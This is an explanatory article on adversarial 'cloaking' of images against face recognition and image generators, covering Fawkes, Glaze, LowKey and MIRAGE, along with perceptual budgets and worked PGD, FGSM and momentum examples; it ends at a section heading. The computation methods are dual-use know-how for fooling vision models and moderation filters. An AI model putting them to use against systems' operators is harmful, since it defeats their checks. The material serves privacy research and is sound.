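# Adversarial cloaking of images: small pixel changes that mislead a model's features

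## What is a cloaked image, and which models is it meant to mislead?

A cloaked image is a digital picture with a faint, computed pattern of pixel changes, called a cloak, added so that a machine-learning model describes the picture wrongly while people see almost no difference. People use cloaks mostly to keep photographs of themselves out of face recognition, and to stop image generators from copying their art or altering their pictures.

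*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents an early cloaking tool built for the following situation. A woman called Alice cloaks her photographs before posting them online. A company scrapes them and uses them, labelled with her name, to build a facial recognition system. Later, a street camera captures her face. Because this picture isn't cloaked, the system extracts its features accurately. Those features are not close to the ones from Alice's cloaked photographs, so the system returns someone else's name.

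Their example of such a company was Clearview AI, which had by then collected more than 3 billion photographs. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company was challenging a British regulator's fine in October 2026 and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business.

### How a picture becomes a list of numbers

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. Comparing two photographs of a face number by number is close to useless, because a turn of the head or a change in lighting alters most of the grid. Recognition systems therefore use a feature extractor, a neural network that turns the grid x into a much shorter list of numbers called the feature vector. The extractor is usually written Φ and the vector Φ(x).

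Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, reduced each face to a vector of 128 numbers, without deciding in advance what each number should represent. They trained the network on sets of three pictures, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted it until the two matching pictures were closer to each other than either was to the third, by a set margin. They measured the distance between two vectors by adding up the squares of the 128 differences. FaceNet scales every vector to length 1, so this distance always falls between 0 (identical vectors) and 4 (vectors pointing in opposite directions). In the paper's example pairs, a cut-off of 1.1 correctly separates all the same-person pairs from the different-person pairs.

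The set of all possible vectors is the feature space, and each picture is a point in it. Instead of distance, many later papers report cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1, the two measures are equivalent because squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so FaceNet's squared distance of 1.1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.45. Nearness in this space is the network's measure of likeness, which usually agrees with what people see, and a cloak exploits the cases where it doesn't.

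A working face-recognition system adds steps around the extractor. *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition by Wenger, Shan and colleagues, describes enrolment and matching. In enrolment, the operator collects pictures of people whose names it knows, runs them through the extractor and stores the vectors in a reference database. When an unknown face arrives, the system computes its vector, finds the nearest stored one, and declares a match if the two are close enough. The system also alters the posted photograph before the extractor receives it. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) explains that deployed systems first detect the face, locate five landmarks on it, rotate and scale it to fit a template, and crop it.

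Image generators also use feature vectors, but they have to turn them back into pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes training a text-to-image model with an extractor that computes Φ(x) from a picture and a second network that predicts a feature vector from the picture's caption. Training adjusts the second network until its prediction fits Φ(x). When a user later types a prompt, this network produces a vector for it, and a decoder turns the vector into an image. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) describes editing models that encode the supplied photograph and start generating from that encoding instead of from random numbers. A wrong encoding therefore gives the edit a wrong starting point.

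### The terms that cloaking takes from attack research

A cloak is a kind of adversarial example, an input that looks natural but contains a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the field's standard example, in which a classifier labels a photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a second photograph that people cannot tell from the first. A cloak is usually designed to change an image's feature vector rather than its label, and often pushes that vector towards the vector of a target image, which shows another person or style.

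The perturbation budget limits how large or how visible the change may be. Some researchers cap the change to each colour value in the image. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) sets this cap at 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps in a value's range. Others limit the perceptual distance, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. Shan and colleagues use one such measure, DSSIM, to set the budget for Fawkes.

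Alice cannot download Clearview's network, so she has to compute her cloak on a surrogate model, usually a public one, and hope that it also works on the system that eventually processes her picture. If it does, the cloak is said to transfer. Attack researchers call the setting white-box when they have access to the target model and black-box when they don't. The black-box setting is harder for the attacker, and it is normally the one faced by people protecting their own photos.

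Purification covers whatever the other side does to a cloaked picture to weaken the cloak before a model uses it. Blurring counts, and so does rebuilding the picture with a generator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, put the whole problem into two conditions. Write x̃ for the cloaked picture, d for a measure of visible difference, ε for the budget, g for any processing after release, F for the unwanted system and y for the output its operator wants. The cloak must satisfy

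d(x, x̃) ≤ ε and F(g(x̃)) ≠ y.

The owner chooses x̃ before the other side chooses g. What y stands for depends on the use. There are three uses, which are best considered separately because a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

### Cloaking pictures that a system will learn from or enrol

This is Alice's case. She first cloaks her photos and posts them. The tracker (the Fawkes paper's word for whoever runs the recognition system) then scrapes them and uses them to train a model or enrol her in the system. The cloak succeeds if the system later fails to connect an uncloaked picture of her with her name.

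Shan and colleagues assume that Alice has a laptop and a public feature extractor, and that the tracker has far more computing power but wants to recognise many people and has no special interest in her. Someone who wanted to track Alice in particular could hire a private investigator. They also initially assume that the tracker has only cloaked pictures of her, which they acknowledge is optimistic because friends, employers and government websites post pictures too. Wenger and colleagues rate a person's control over such images as moderate for photographs on her own social media and low for those from a friend's upload, a surveillance camera or a government database.

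Fawkes assumes that the tracker trains a classifier on the scraped pictures, with Alice as one of the classes. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) object that strong commercial systems do no such training for each individual. These systems use a large, already trained extractor, store the vectors of known faces (the gallery) and look up the nearest ones to each new picture (the probe). Police often want a list of suspects, so a system that ranks Alice thirtieth may still have found her. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore use a stricter test of success, checking whether the right name appears among the 50 closest gallery pictures as well as whether it comes first.

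### Cloaking the picture submitted for matching

In this case, the operator already has Alice's true feature vector in the database, perhaps from a passport photograph, and Alice can alter only the new picture that somebody will submit for a match. For example, she might post a portrait without her name and worry that a stranger will run it through a face-search service.

Researchers measure a cloak's success in two ways. Dodging succeeds if the cloaked picture's similarity to Alice's own picture falls below the system's threshold. Impersonation succeeds if its similarity to some other chosen person rises above the threshold. Only dodging directly addresses Alice's worry. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, against an unknown model, successful impersonation does not guarantee successful dodging, because a portrait can be close enough to a stranger's vector to match it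 and still match Alice.

This kind of cloak protects one picture, once. It can't protect Alice from a street camera, because she never has that file to alter. Some researchers have tried to overcome this by printing the pattern on spectacle frames or a hat sticker, but that technique is different and conspicuous. Wenger and colleagues note that operators often enrol query pictures in the reference database after identifying them, so a cloaked query could become a cloaked reference. None of the tools they surveyed used this possibility.

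### Cloaking pictures against a generator

Someone can download an illustrator's online portfolio and fine-tune a public image generator on it, continuing the model's training on those few pictures until it reproduces the style on request. This is called personalisation. In early 2023, Shan, Cryan and colleagues reported that it could take as few as 20 artworks and less than 20 minutes on a low-end consumer graphics card. The artist can act only before uploading the pictures. A cloak succeeds if the fine-tuned model, asked for the artist's style, produces pictures recognisably in another one. No threshold defines when a style is recognisably different, so Shan and colleagues asked professional artists to judge and used an automatic score as a supplement.

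Editing needs no training. The editor gives the model one photograph and an instruction, and gets a picture back. In an example from Salman and colleagues, the model is asked to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. The owner again cloaks the photograph before publishing it, and succeeds if the edit comes out unrealistic or unrelated to the photograph. Salman and colleagues aim to make malicious editing laborious again, not impossible, since people could always do it by hand.

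Their method needs access to the editing model, which the owner of a photograph does not have for the big commercial services. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the owner knows someone may put the picture through GPT-Image, Gemini or Grok, but not which, and can compute only on open models. It therefore targets the moderation filter that screens pictures before any editing takes place. The cloak moves the picture's features towards those of forbidden material, and it succeeds if the service refuses the request. This is still a cloak in the ordinary sense, although it blocks the picture before it reaches the generator. The threat model allows the person editing to process the picture, but not to reword the instruction to get round the refusal, which a determined person might do.

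### Misleading a model or leaving it nothing to learn

Cloaked images are easy to confuse with unlearnable examples, which are also protected by added noise. Huang and colleagues designed unlearnable examples to be useless as training data. A network learns by correcting its errors, so they computed noise that brings the error on a picture close to zero before the network has learned anything real from it. With almost no error to correct, the network doesn't learn the picture's content. Ideally, a model trained on these pictures does no better than guessing on ordinary ones.

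A tracker who trains a model on Fawkes-cloaked photographs of Alice will find that it recognises other people, and even Alice in her cloaked pictures, but it has attached her name to the wrong region of feature space. Shan, Wenger and colleagues designed Fawkes this way because a tracker who sees the model fail on one person may realise that she is evading it and take countermeasures.

Cloaks and unlearnable photographs also differ in scale. Wenger and colleagues point out that companies train face extractors on millions of pictures, so unlearnable photographs damage an extractor only if they make up a large part of the training set. A cloak is meant to change one person's entry in the database, and in principle that person can apply it alone.

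The literature does not label these protections consistently. Zhang and colleagues sort them by when the misuse happens, so they group the Glaze tool with unlearnable examples because it acts when somebody trains a model. But Glaze works as a cloak, because it shifts an artwork's features towards a different style.

### From adversarial examples to Glaze

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They also reported that such changes often fooled separately trained networks, and cloaking on a surrogate depends on this. Two years later, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues ignored the label and instead made a picture's internal features resemble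 those of a second, quite different picture. This is most of what a cloak does, though Sabour and colleagues were studying an attack.

Fawkes, in 2020, let people apply the technique to photographs of themselves. It notes that in this set-up the users are the "attackers" and the trackers are the "targets". LowKey followed in 2021. It targets gallery look-up instead of classifier training, includes face detection and alignment in the computation, and provides a web tool for people who would never install research code. Other groups then tried applying the cloak as synthetic make-up or using a generator to redraw the face.

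Artists began to seek cloaking tools as image generators became popular. In September 2022, artists approached the Chicago laboratory behind Fawkes, and their collaboration produced Glaze in early 2023. Glaze uses a "style cloak" to shift an image's style features, rather than facial features as Fawkes did. Salman and colleagues published their protection against image editing at about the same time.

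## How can a change too small to see move an image far in feature space?

A cloak changes tens of thousands of colour values, and each change pushes the network's output in the same direction. One change alone barely affects the output or what a person sees, but the network adds the effects together, so the output changes a lot.

### A worked example

Take a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels. With three colours per pixel it holds 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. Scale them to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that one number in the feature vector is a plain weighted sum of them:

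f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₇₆₃₂x₃₇₆₃₂

Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, in no particular pattern. Now shift every value by 2/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds only about 0.00008 to f, but together they add

37,632 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 2.95.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift instead, most of the shifts cancel out. The remainder grows only with the square root of the number of values, so its typical size is √37,632 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.015. Both patterns change every pixel by the same amount and would look like the same faint grain to a person, but the coordinated one moves the feature 194 times as far.

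If each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.25 across ordinary pictures, which is plausible, f has a standard deviation of about 0.49. The cloak's change of 2.95 is then about six standard deviations, so it moves f further than swapping the photograph for almost any other would. The effect grows with picture size, and at 224 by 224 pixels the ratio rises from 194 to 388.

### Where deep networks depart from the sum

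A real extractor stacks many weighted sums, with a non-linear step after each, such as setting negative results to zero. For a very small change, the stack behaves almost like one weighted sum. But the weights of that sum differ from picture to picture and shift as the cloak grows, so cloaking software has to keep recomputing them. The distance a picture can move is also limited, because a white pixel can't get any brighter, and if the extractor scales its vectors to length 1, as FaceNet does, the picture can't move further than the opposite side of the feature space.

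Doubling the limit on pixel changes doesn't double the shift in feature space. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) compared the main directions in which a generator's internal values vary for cloaked and uncloaked pictures. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the cloak had not changed these directions. For the five strongest directions, the similarity was 0.30 when each colour value could change by up to 4/255, 0.22 at 8/255 and 0.14 at 16/255, so most of the drop from 1 had already occurred at the smallest limit.

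A network's sensitivity to small changes also depends on what it has learned, not only on the number of pixels. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) attacked networks that identify bird species. With changes of at most 1/255, the attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%. Another network had the same design and just as many inputs, but had undergone adversarial training, meaning that it learned from attacked pictures. It was much less accurate to begin with, but its accuracy fell only from 34.6% to 27.8%.

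How far a picture moves also depends on which model's features are measured. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) examined a small set of pictures treated with Glaze or with Nightshade, a related tool designed to corrupt what a generator learns about a whole concept, such as "dog". It used the features of a model built to detect and remove such changes. In those features, the pictures still grouped by content, and the protection appeared only as finer structure within the groups.

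### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training produces weights like those in the example because they are useful. In their account, pictures contain faint patterns that predict the right label, and a network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns whether or not people can see them. Earlier work had mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the large number of inputs or by statistical flukes in the training data.

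Their definitions cover a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. The weighted sum above must fail the second test because, when f has variance 1, the average of y · f(x) can't exceed 1, but the worst change of 2/255 lowers y · f(x) by about 6. A cloak can therefore reverse such a feature, however well it predicts.

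To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues changed ordinary training pictures slightly so that a standard network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then saved each picture under that label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures, and it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The only link between the label "cat" and the training pictures was the faint perturbation, so the perturbation must have contained something also found in pictures of real cats.

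In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a network that resisted attack fairly well.

Others dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues concede that some adversarial examples don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in a particular set of trained weights.

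The distinction matters to anyone who uses a surrogate model to cloak a photograph against someone else's model. Separately trained networks probably learn similar predictive patterns, so a cloak that exploits those patterns has a fair chance of working on the other model, while one that exploits a bug in the surrogate may work only on the surrogate.

### Three ways to limit the change

The simplest budget is a cap on how much each colour value can change: |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. It is easy to enforce and report, and researchers have set it anywhere from 4/255 to 32/255. But the cap is the same across the whole picture, while noise is much easier to see on smooth areas than on texture, as Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*. Noise of 8/255 can be invisible in foliage but show up as grain on a flat sky or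 the plain skin of a cartoon face.

*IPV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of protections against image-to-video generators, measured the effect on five kinds of picture. With the cap fixed, the average LPIPS ranged from 0.17 on artworks to 0.27 on natural scenes. Its artworks were densely textured, though, and the result is different for line drawings and cartoons. When Ahn and colleagues applied the cloak of Salman and colleagues to paintings and cartoons, DISTS, a perceptual distance, was 0.181 on the paintings and 0.249 on the cartoons.

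DSSIM, the limit used in Fawkes, does take texture into account. It derives from SSIM, which, as the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) explains, compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two pictures on a scale from −1 to 1. DSSIM is usually (1 − SSIM)/2, so identical pictures score 0. The calculation slides a small window across both pictures. Where the average brightness in the window stays the same, the SSIM score is

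(2c + C) / (v + ṽ + C),

where v and ṽ are the variances of the pixel values in the original and the cloaked window, c is their covariance, and C is a constant of about 58.5 for values from 0 to 255. Random noise of ±8 steps has a variance of 64. On a perfectly flat patch it brings the score down to 58.5/122.5, or 0.48. On a textured patch with a standard deviation of 40, the same noise leaves the score at 0.98.

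DSSIM's weakness is that it then averages over all the windows. At Fawkes's budget of 0.007, the average SSIM can fall to 0.986. In a drawing of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels that is otherwise untouched, this allows ±8 noise across a flat square about 160 pixels wide, which a person might well notice.

DSSIM can also be too strict. *Anti-I2V* (2026) presents a cloak that works partly by shifting colours, and argues that changes people barely notice lower the cloak's SSIM score. Of the six methods it compares, its own has the worst SSIM but the third-best LPIPS.

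Glaze limits its changes using LPIPS, which compares two pictures by running both through a neural network. It takes the differences between their internal values at several layers and combines them using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. LPIPS usually matches human opinion better than older formulas do, but some of its scores are odd. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), trimming two pixels from a picture and resizing it scored as a slightly larger change (0.074) than an adversarial change at 8/255 (0.067). *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that JPEG compression gets low LPIPS scores despite leaving significant artefacts. Because LPIPS is a neural network, software that minimises its score could in principle find changes that it scores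 too low, for the same reasons that cloaks work.

The three limits can't be converted exactly into one another. In *Unlearnable Faces* (2026), methods that all limited pixel changes to 8/255 had LPIPS scores from 0.104 to 0.240. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* tested two versions of one attack. Both had SSIM scores of about 0.96, but their LPIPS scores were 0.24 and 0.38.

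There is also no agreed LPIPS score below which a change is invisible. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats pictures with a score below 0.2 as generally similar, while the Glaze paper calls 0.2 clearly visible. *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. It declines to call any of these changes imperceptible, noting that a low score shows only that the measured distortion is low.

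### What protection costs in visibility

Early results on face recognition suggested that small pixel changes were enough. Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes protected every test picture once the DSSIM budget exceeded 0.005, and they described even 0.007 as barely detectable on a full-size colour image. In that test, Alice and the tracker used the same feature extractor, which is the easiest case.

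In their study of Glaze, Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 artists three pairs of original and cloaked artworks, and asked whether the artist would post the cloaked version on a personal website. At an LPIPS of 0.05, more than 92% were willing. Making the cloak less visible, at 0.03, raised this only to 94.3%. At 0.2, 32.8% were still willing, which surprised the researchers. Some artists explained that losing their style would be worse than losing some image quality, and more than 80% said they already posted watermarked or low-resolution copies.

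Raising the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the share of cases in which artists judged the protection successful only from 93.3% to 96.1%. It also lost most of the artists who had been willing to use the cloak. Their willingness reflects how much visible change they tolerate, and an artist who fears being copied may accept a blemish that a client would object to.

Later work suggests that the trade-off between visibility and protection is worse for some pictures. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) cloaked 300 artworks with six methods at nine strengths, then personalised a generator on each artwork separately. They counted an artwork as protected if its score reached the level at which human raters judged about half of the generated pictures to have lost the style or to be too distorted to use. When every artwork was cloaked with the same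 method and strength, at an average LPIPS of 0.15, between 10% and 18% were not protected, depending on the automatic score. Among the quarter of artworks that were hardest to protect, the range was 22% to 49%.

To succeed on 90% of the artworks with a single setting, the methods needed an average LPIPS of 0.156 to 0.225. That is three or four times Glaze's default, and the upper end is in the range that most of the surveyed artists refused. The comparison is loose because Glaze was not among the six methods. Still, an artist who relies on an average success rate may post an image on which the method failed.

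Kang and colleagues get a better trade-off between protection and visible change by fitting the cloak to each artwork. Their program, PATINA, makes one quick trial cloak, predicts how well each method and strength would work, and uses the weakest cloak predicted to be enough. At the same average LPIPS of 0.15, only 2% to 4% of artworks fell short, and 90% passed at an LPIPS of about 0.09 to 0.11.

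Ahn and colleagues instead change where the noise goes. Their tool, Impasto, estimates how noticeable a change would be at each point and weakens the cloak where people would see it. Smooth areas still need some cloaking, because a generator can learn the style from any part left uncloaked. Impasto reduced the DISTS distance for the Salman cloak from 0.181 to 0.158 on paintings and from 0.249 to 0.206 on cartoons, while keeping protection roughly equal.

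### What people notice

Viewer studies from 2025 and 2026 found that bigger changes are easier to see, as the formulas predict. Their results differ widely on how visible changes are at a given limit.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs, one original and one cloaked. The volunteers could pick either photograph as the cloaked one or say that the two were the same. They found the cloaked one 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. The paper treats 35% as chance because there were three possible answers. But "the same" was never correct, so anyone who saw no difference and said so would have scored zero. The 35% may therefore include many real detections.

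*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* asked 330 people to look at bird photographs one at a time, without the originals for comparison, and say whether each had been altered. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but caught most of the altered photographs at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about pictures, reported almost the opposite. Its viewers also judged single pictures and knew that some were altered, yet they flagged only 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The attack method seems to explain part of the gap. In a second test, ten people saw pictures from four attacks, all with the same per-pixel limit of 16/255, and picked the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of one attack's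 pictures and only about 30% of those from each of the two least visible attacks. These figures are not detection rates, since every picture was altered and people had to pick half, but they rank the attacks by visibility, which the shared per-pixel limit does not.

All these viewers were looking for something wrong with the images. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) points out that friends looking at a shared photo don't have the original to compare it with, so weak changes pass unnoticed. The lack of an original helps hide a subtle change to a face, but it helps less with visible grain, which the bird study's participants could spot without one.

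People may also accept a large change if it looks natural. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) hides much of its perturbation in altered lighting, which can change pixel values a lot. In its survey, 72 people rated visible artefacts from 1 to 5. Untouched photographs got a 4 or 5 in 7.4% of ratings, the relit ones in 34.5%, and pictures from two noise-based methods in 61.1% and 74.1%. The paper also measured total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This ranked the two noise-based methods in the opposite order, with a score more than twice as high for the one whose artefacts people found less visible.

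## How is a cloak computed?

A program computes a cloak in small, repeated steps. At each step, it runs the picture through the surrogate model, works out which way to change each colour value to move the feature vector in the wanted direction, and changes the values slightly. It needs a definition of the wanted direction and a way to keep the total change within the budget.

### Away from the true features, or towards a target

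Write δ for the cloak, so that the cloaked picture is x + δ. The most direct aim is to move the picture's features as far as the budget allows:

maximise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ over δ, subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two vectors. Shan and colleagues call this the ideal design, but Fawkes actually solves a different problem. It takes a target image x_T of another person and moves Alice's features towards that person's:

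minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖ over δ, subject to the same budget.

They give two reasons for using a target. First, feature space is complicated, and the search is faster when it has a fixed point to aim for. Second, a search that only maximises distance can produce extreme feature vectors, which a tracker could find by looking for outliers. A vector that resembles another person's is harder to spot.

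The benefit of a target is clearest at the start of the search. Before the program has changed anything, the distance from Φ(x) is zero, its minimum. The gradient lists how much a tiny change in each colour value would alter the result, and for the squared distance every entry is zero at this point. Because this gradient gives no direction, programs that maximise distance usually begin by adding random noise. With a target, the gradient normally gives a usable direction straight away.

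The best targeted cloak can never move the features further than the best untargeted one, because the untargeted search could also find any cloak that the targeted search finds.

### Fawkes, step by step

Fawkes begins by choosing whom Alice should resemble. It draws a number of candidates at random from a public collection of labelled faces and computes a centroid C_k for each, the average of the feature vectors of that person's pictures. It then picks

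T = the candidate k with the largest value of min over x of ‖Φ(x) − C_k‖,

where x runs over all the photographs Alice wants to post. In words, it measures how close each candidate comes to the nearest of Alice's photographs, and takes the candidate who stays furthest away.

Suppose Alice has three photographs. Bob's centroid is at distances 1.2, 1.1 and 0.6 from them, and Carl's is at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Bob is further away on average, but Fawkes chooses Carl because one of Alice's photographs is already fairly close to Bob and would not move far if he were the target. In the paper's illustration, Patrick Dempsey is the target for photographs of Gwyneth Paltrow. The target doesn't have to be someone the tracker knows, and Shan and colleagues made sure it wasn't in their experiments.

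Next, Fawkes pairs each of Alice's photographs with a randomly chosen picture of the target and computes a separate cloak for each pair. The cloaks therefore differ from photograph to photograph, which Shan and colleagues expect will make them harder to detect and remove.

The budget enters the computation as a penalty. Fawkes minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖ + λ · max(d(x, x + δ) − ε, 0),

where d is DSSIM and ε is 0.007. While the cloak is within the budget, the second term is zero and only the features count. Beyond the budget, the penalty grows with the overrun. If λ were 100, a DSSIM of 0.009 would cost 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, and the overrun would pay only if it brought the features more than 0.2 closer to the target. The paper states that as λ grows without limit, the cloaked picture becomes visually identical to the original. The formula promises less than that, since even an enormous λ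 only keeps the picture within the budget.

Every colour value also has to stay between 0 and 255. In its usual form, Fawkes ensures this with a change of variable, writing each value as 127.5 × (1 + tanh w) and searching over w. Because tanh w always lies between −1 and 1, the colour value stays in range for any w. One drawback is that tanh flattens at both ends, so pixels that are almost black or almost white respond weakly to changes in w.

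Shan and colleagues searched for each cloak by running 1,000 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.5. Adam is a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each value according to its recent gradients. Each step sends the picture forwards through the extractor and the gradient backwards, so cloaking 50 photographs takes 50,000 steps. Shan (2025) describes the same algorithm and settings in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*.

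When Shan and colleagues plotted the features from the extractor used to compute the cloaks, the cloaked photographs lay among the target's pictures. The same cloaks moved the photographs only slightly towards the target on a different extractor, so the researchers had to retrain the surrogate.

In the last step of the Fawkes procedure, Alice has to keep uncloaked pictures of herself from circulating under her name. She can remove her name tags from friends' photographs, but Shan and colleagues cite work showing that a third party may be able to restore the tags by comparing friend lists.

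### Signed-gradient methods

Many other cloaking tools use a simpler search that comes from attack research. Its oldest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It computes the gradient, then moves each colour value up or down by the full budget, depending only on the sign of that value's slope.

A single step relies on slopes that hold only near the original picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method for attacks on classifiers, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Adapted to a cloak with a target, one step is

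x_new = Π( x_old − α · sign(∇L) ),

where L is the squared distance to the target's features, ∇L is its gradient, α is the step size and Π is the projection. The projection returns any value that has gone too far to the nearest permitted one. With a cap on each colour value this is trivial, because each value can be checked alone. DSSIM depends on many pixels at once and has no such simple projection, which makes a penalty like the one in Fawkes convenient.

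Two steps are easy to work by hand. Take a picture with four grey pixels, all at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an extractor that computes two features:

f₁ = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄
f₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

Both features start at 0. The target's features are (1, −0.5), so the squared distance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The step size is 0.02, and no pixel may differ from its original value by more than 0.03.

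The gradient adds up each pixel's effect on the two gaps:

2 × [(f₁ − 1) × (1, −1, 1, −1) + (f₂ + 0.5) × (1, 1, −1, −1)] = (−1, 3, −3, 1).

A negative slope means that raising the pixel brings the features closer to the target, so the program raises pixels 1 and 3 by 0.02 and lowers pixels 2 and 4 by the same amount. After this step the gradient is (−0.84, 2.84, −2.84, 0.84). The signs haven't changed, so the second step moves each pixel another 0.02 in the same direction. That would put each pixel 0.04 from its starting value, so the projection reduces the change to 0.03.

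| | Pixels | Features | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | (0, 0) | 1.25 |
| After step 1 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.48 | (0.08, 0) | 1.096 |
| After step 2 | 0.53, 0.47, 0.53, 0.47 | (0.12, 0) | 1.024 |

A third step would change nothing, because the signs are still the same and every pixel is at its limit. This is the best cloak that the limit allows. It reduces the squared distance by only 18%, because there are only four pixels to change.

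The second feature, f₂, never changes, although the target is −0.5. Changes to pixels 2 and 3 move both features toward their targets, but changes to pixels 1 and 4 can move one feature closer only by moving the other further away. The program uses pixels 1 and 4 to move f₁ closer because its gap is larger, and the effects on f₂ then cancel exactly.

Taking the sign of the slope uses the whole allowance on every pixel. If the program in the example had instead moved each pixel in proportion to its slope, with the largest change still 0.02, pixels 1 and 4 would have moved by only 0.0067, and the squared distance after one step would have been 1.120 instead of 1.096. Mądry and colleagues give a more modest reason for taking the sign, which is that it makes the step size easier to choose.

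Without a target, four different cloaks would score equally well on the objective here, because each moves the features by 0.12, though in a different direction.

A real network's landscape is far less regular, and a search could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at solutions that were far apart but had very similar scores, and the scores levelled off after a few steps. These attacks were on classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the result may not carry over to face extractors. But it suggests that a picture has many different cloaks of about the same strength, and that repeating the search gains little.

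The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, changes one thing. Instead of following only the latest gradient, it keeps a running total:

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇L / ‖∇L‖,

and takes the sign of that total. Zhong and Deng (2022), in *OPOM*, note that μ is usually 1. Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel are 0.5 at the first step and −0.2 at the second. PGD would move the pixel one way and then straight back. With momentum the total is 0.3, still positive, so the pixel keeps going. The purpose is to steady the search and carry it past poor solutions. In the four-pixel example it would make no difference, because no slope ever changes sign.

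*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces earlier figures on how often all three methods make a face pass for a chosen other person. Averaged over four recognition models, FGSM succeeded 28.1% of the time, PGD 45.5% and MI-FGSM 50.8%. The gap depends heavily on the model. Single-step FGSM did nearly as well as the others against MobileFace (53.0%, compared with 57.3% for PGD and 58.9% for MI-FGSM), but it almost always failed against FaceNet (1.4%, compared with 19.6% and 27.1%).

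These searches are similar to the one in Fawkes. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) treats momentum and Adam as interchangeable additions to PGD, and tanh as a substitute for clipping pixel values. The objective and budget probably affect the finished cloak more than the choice of iterative method does.

### Why the system misses an uncloaked photograph

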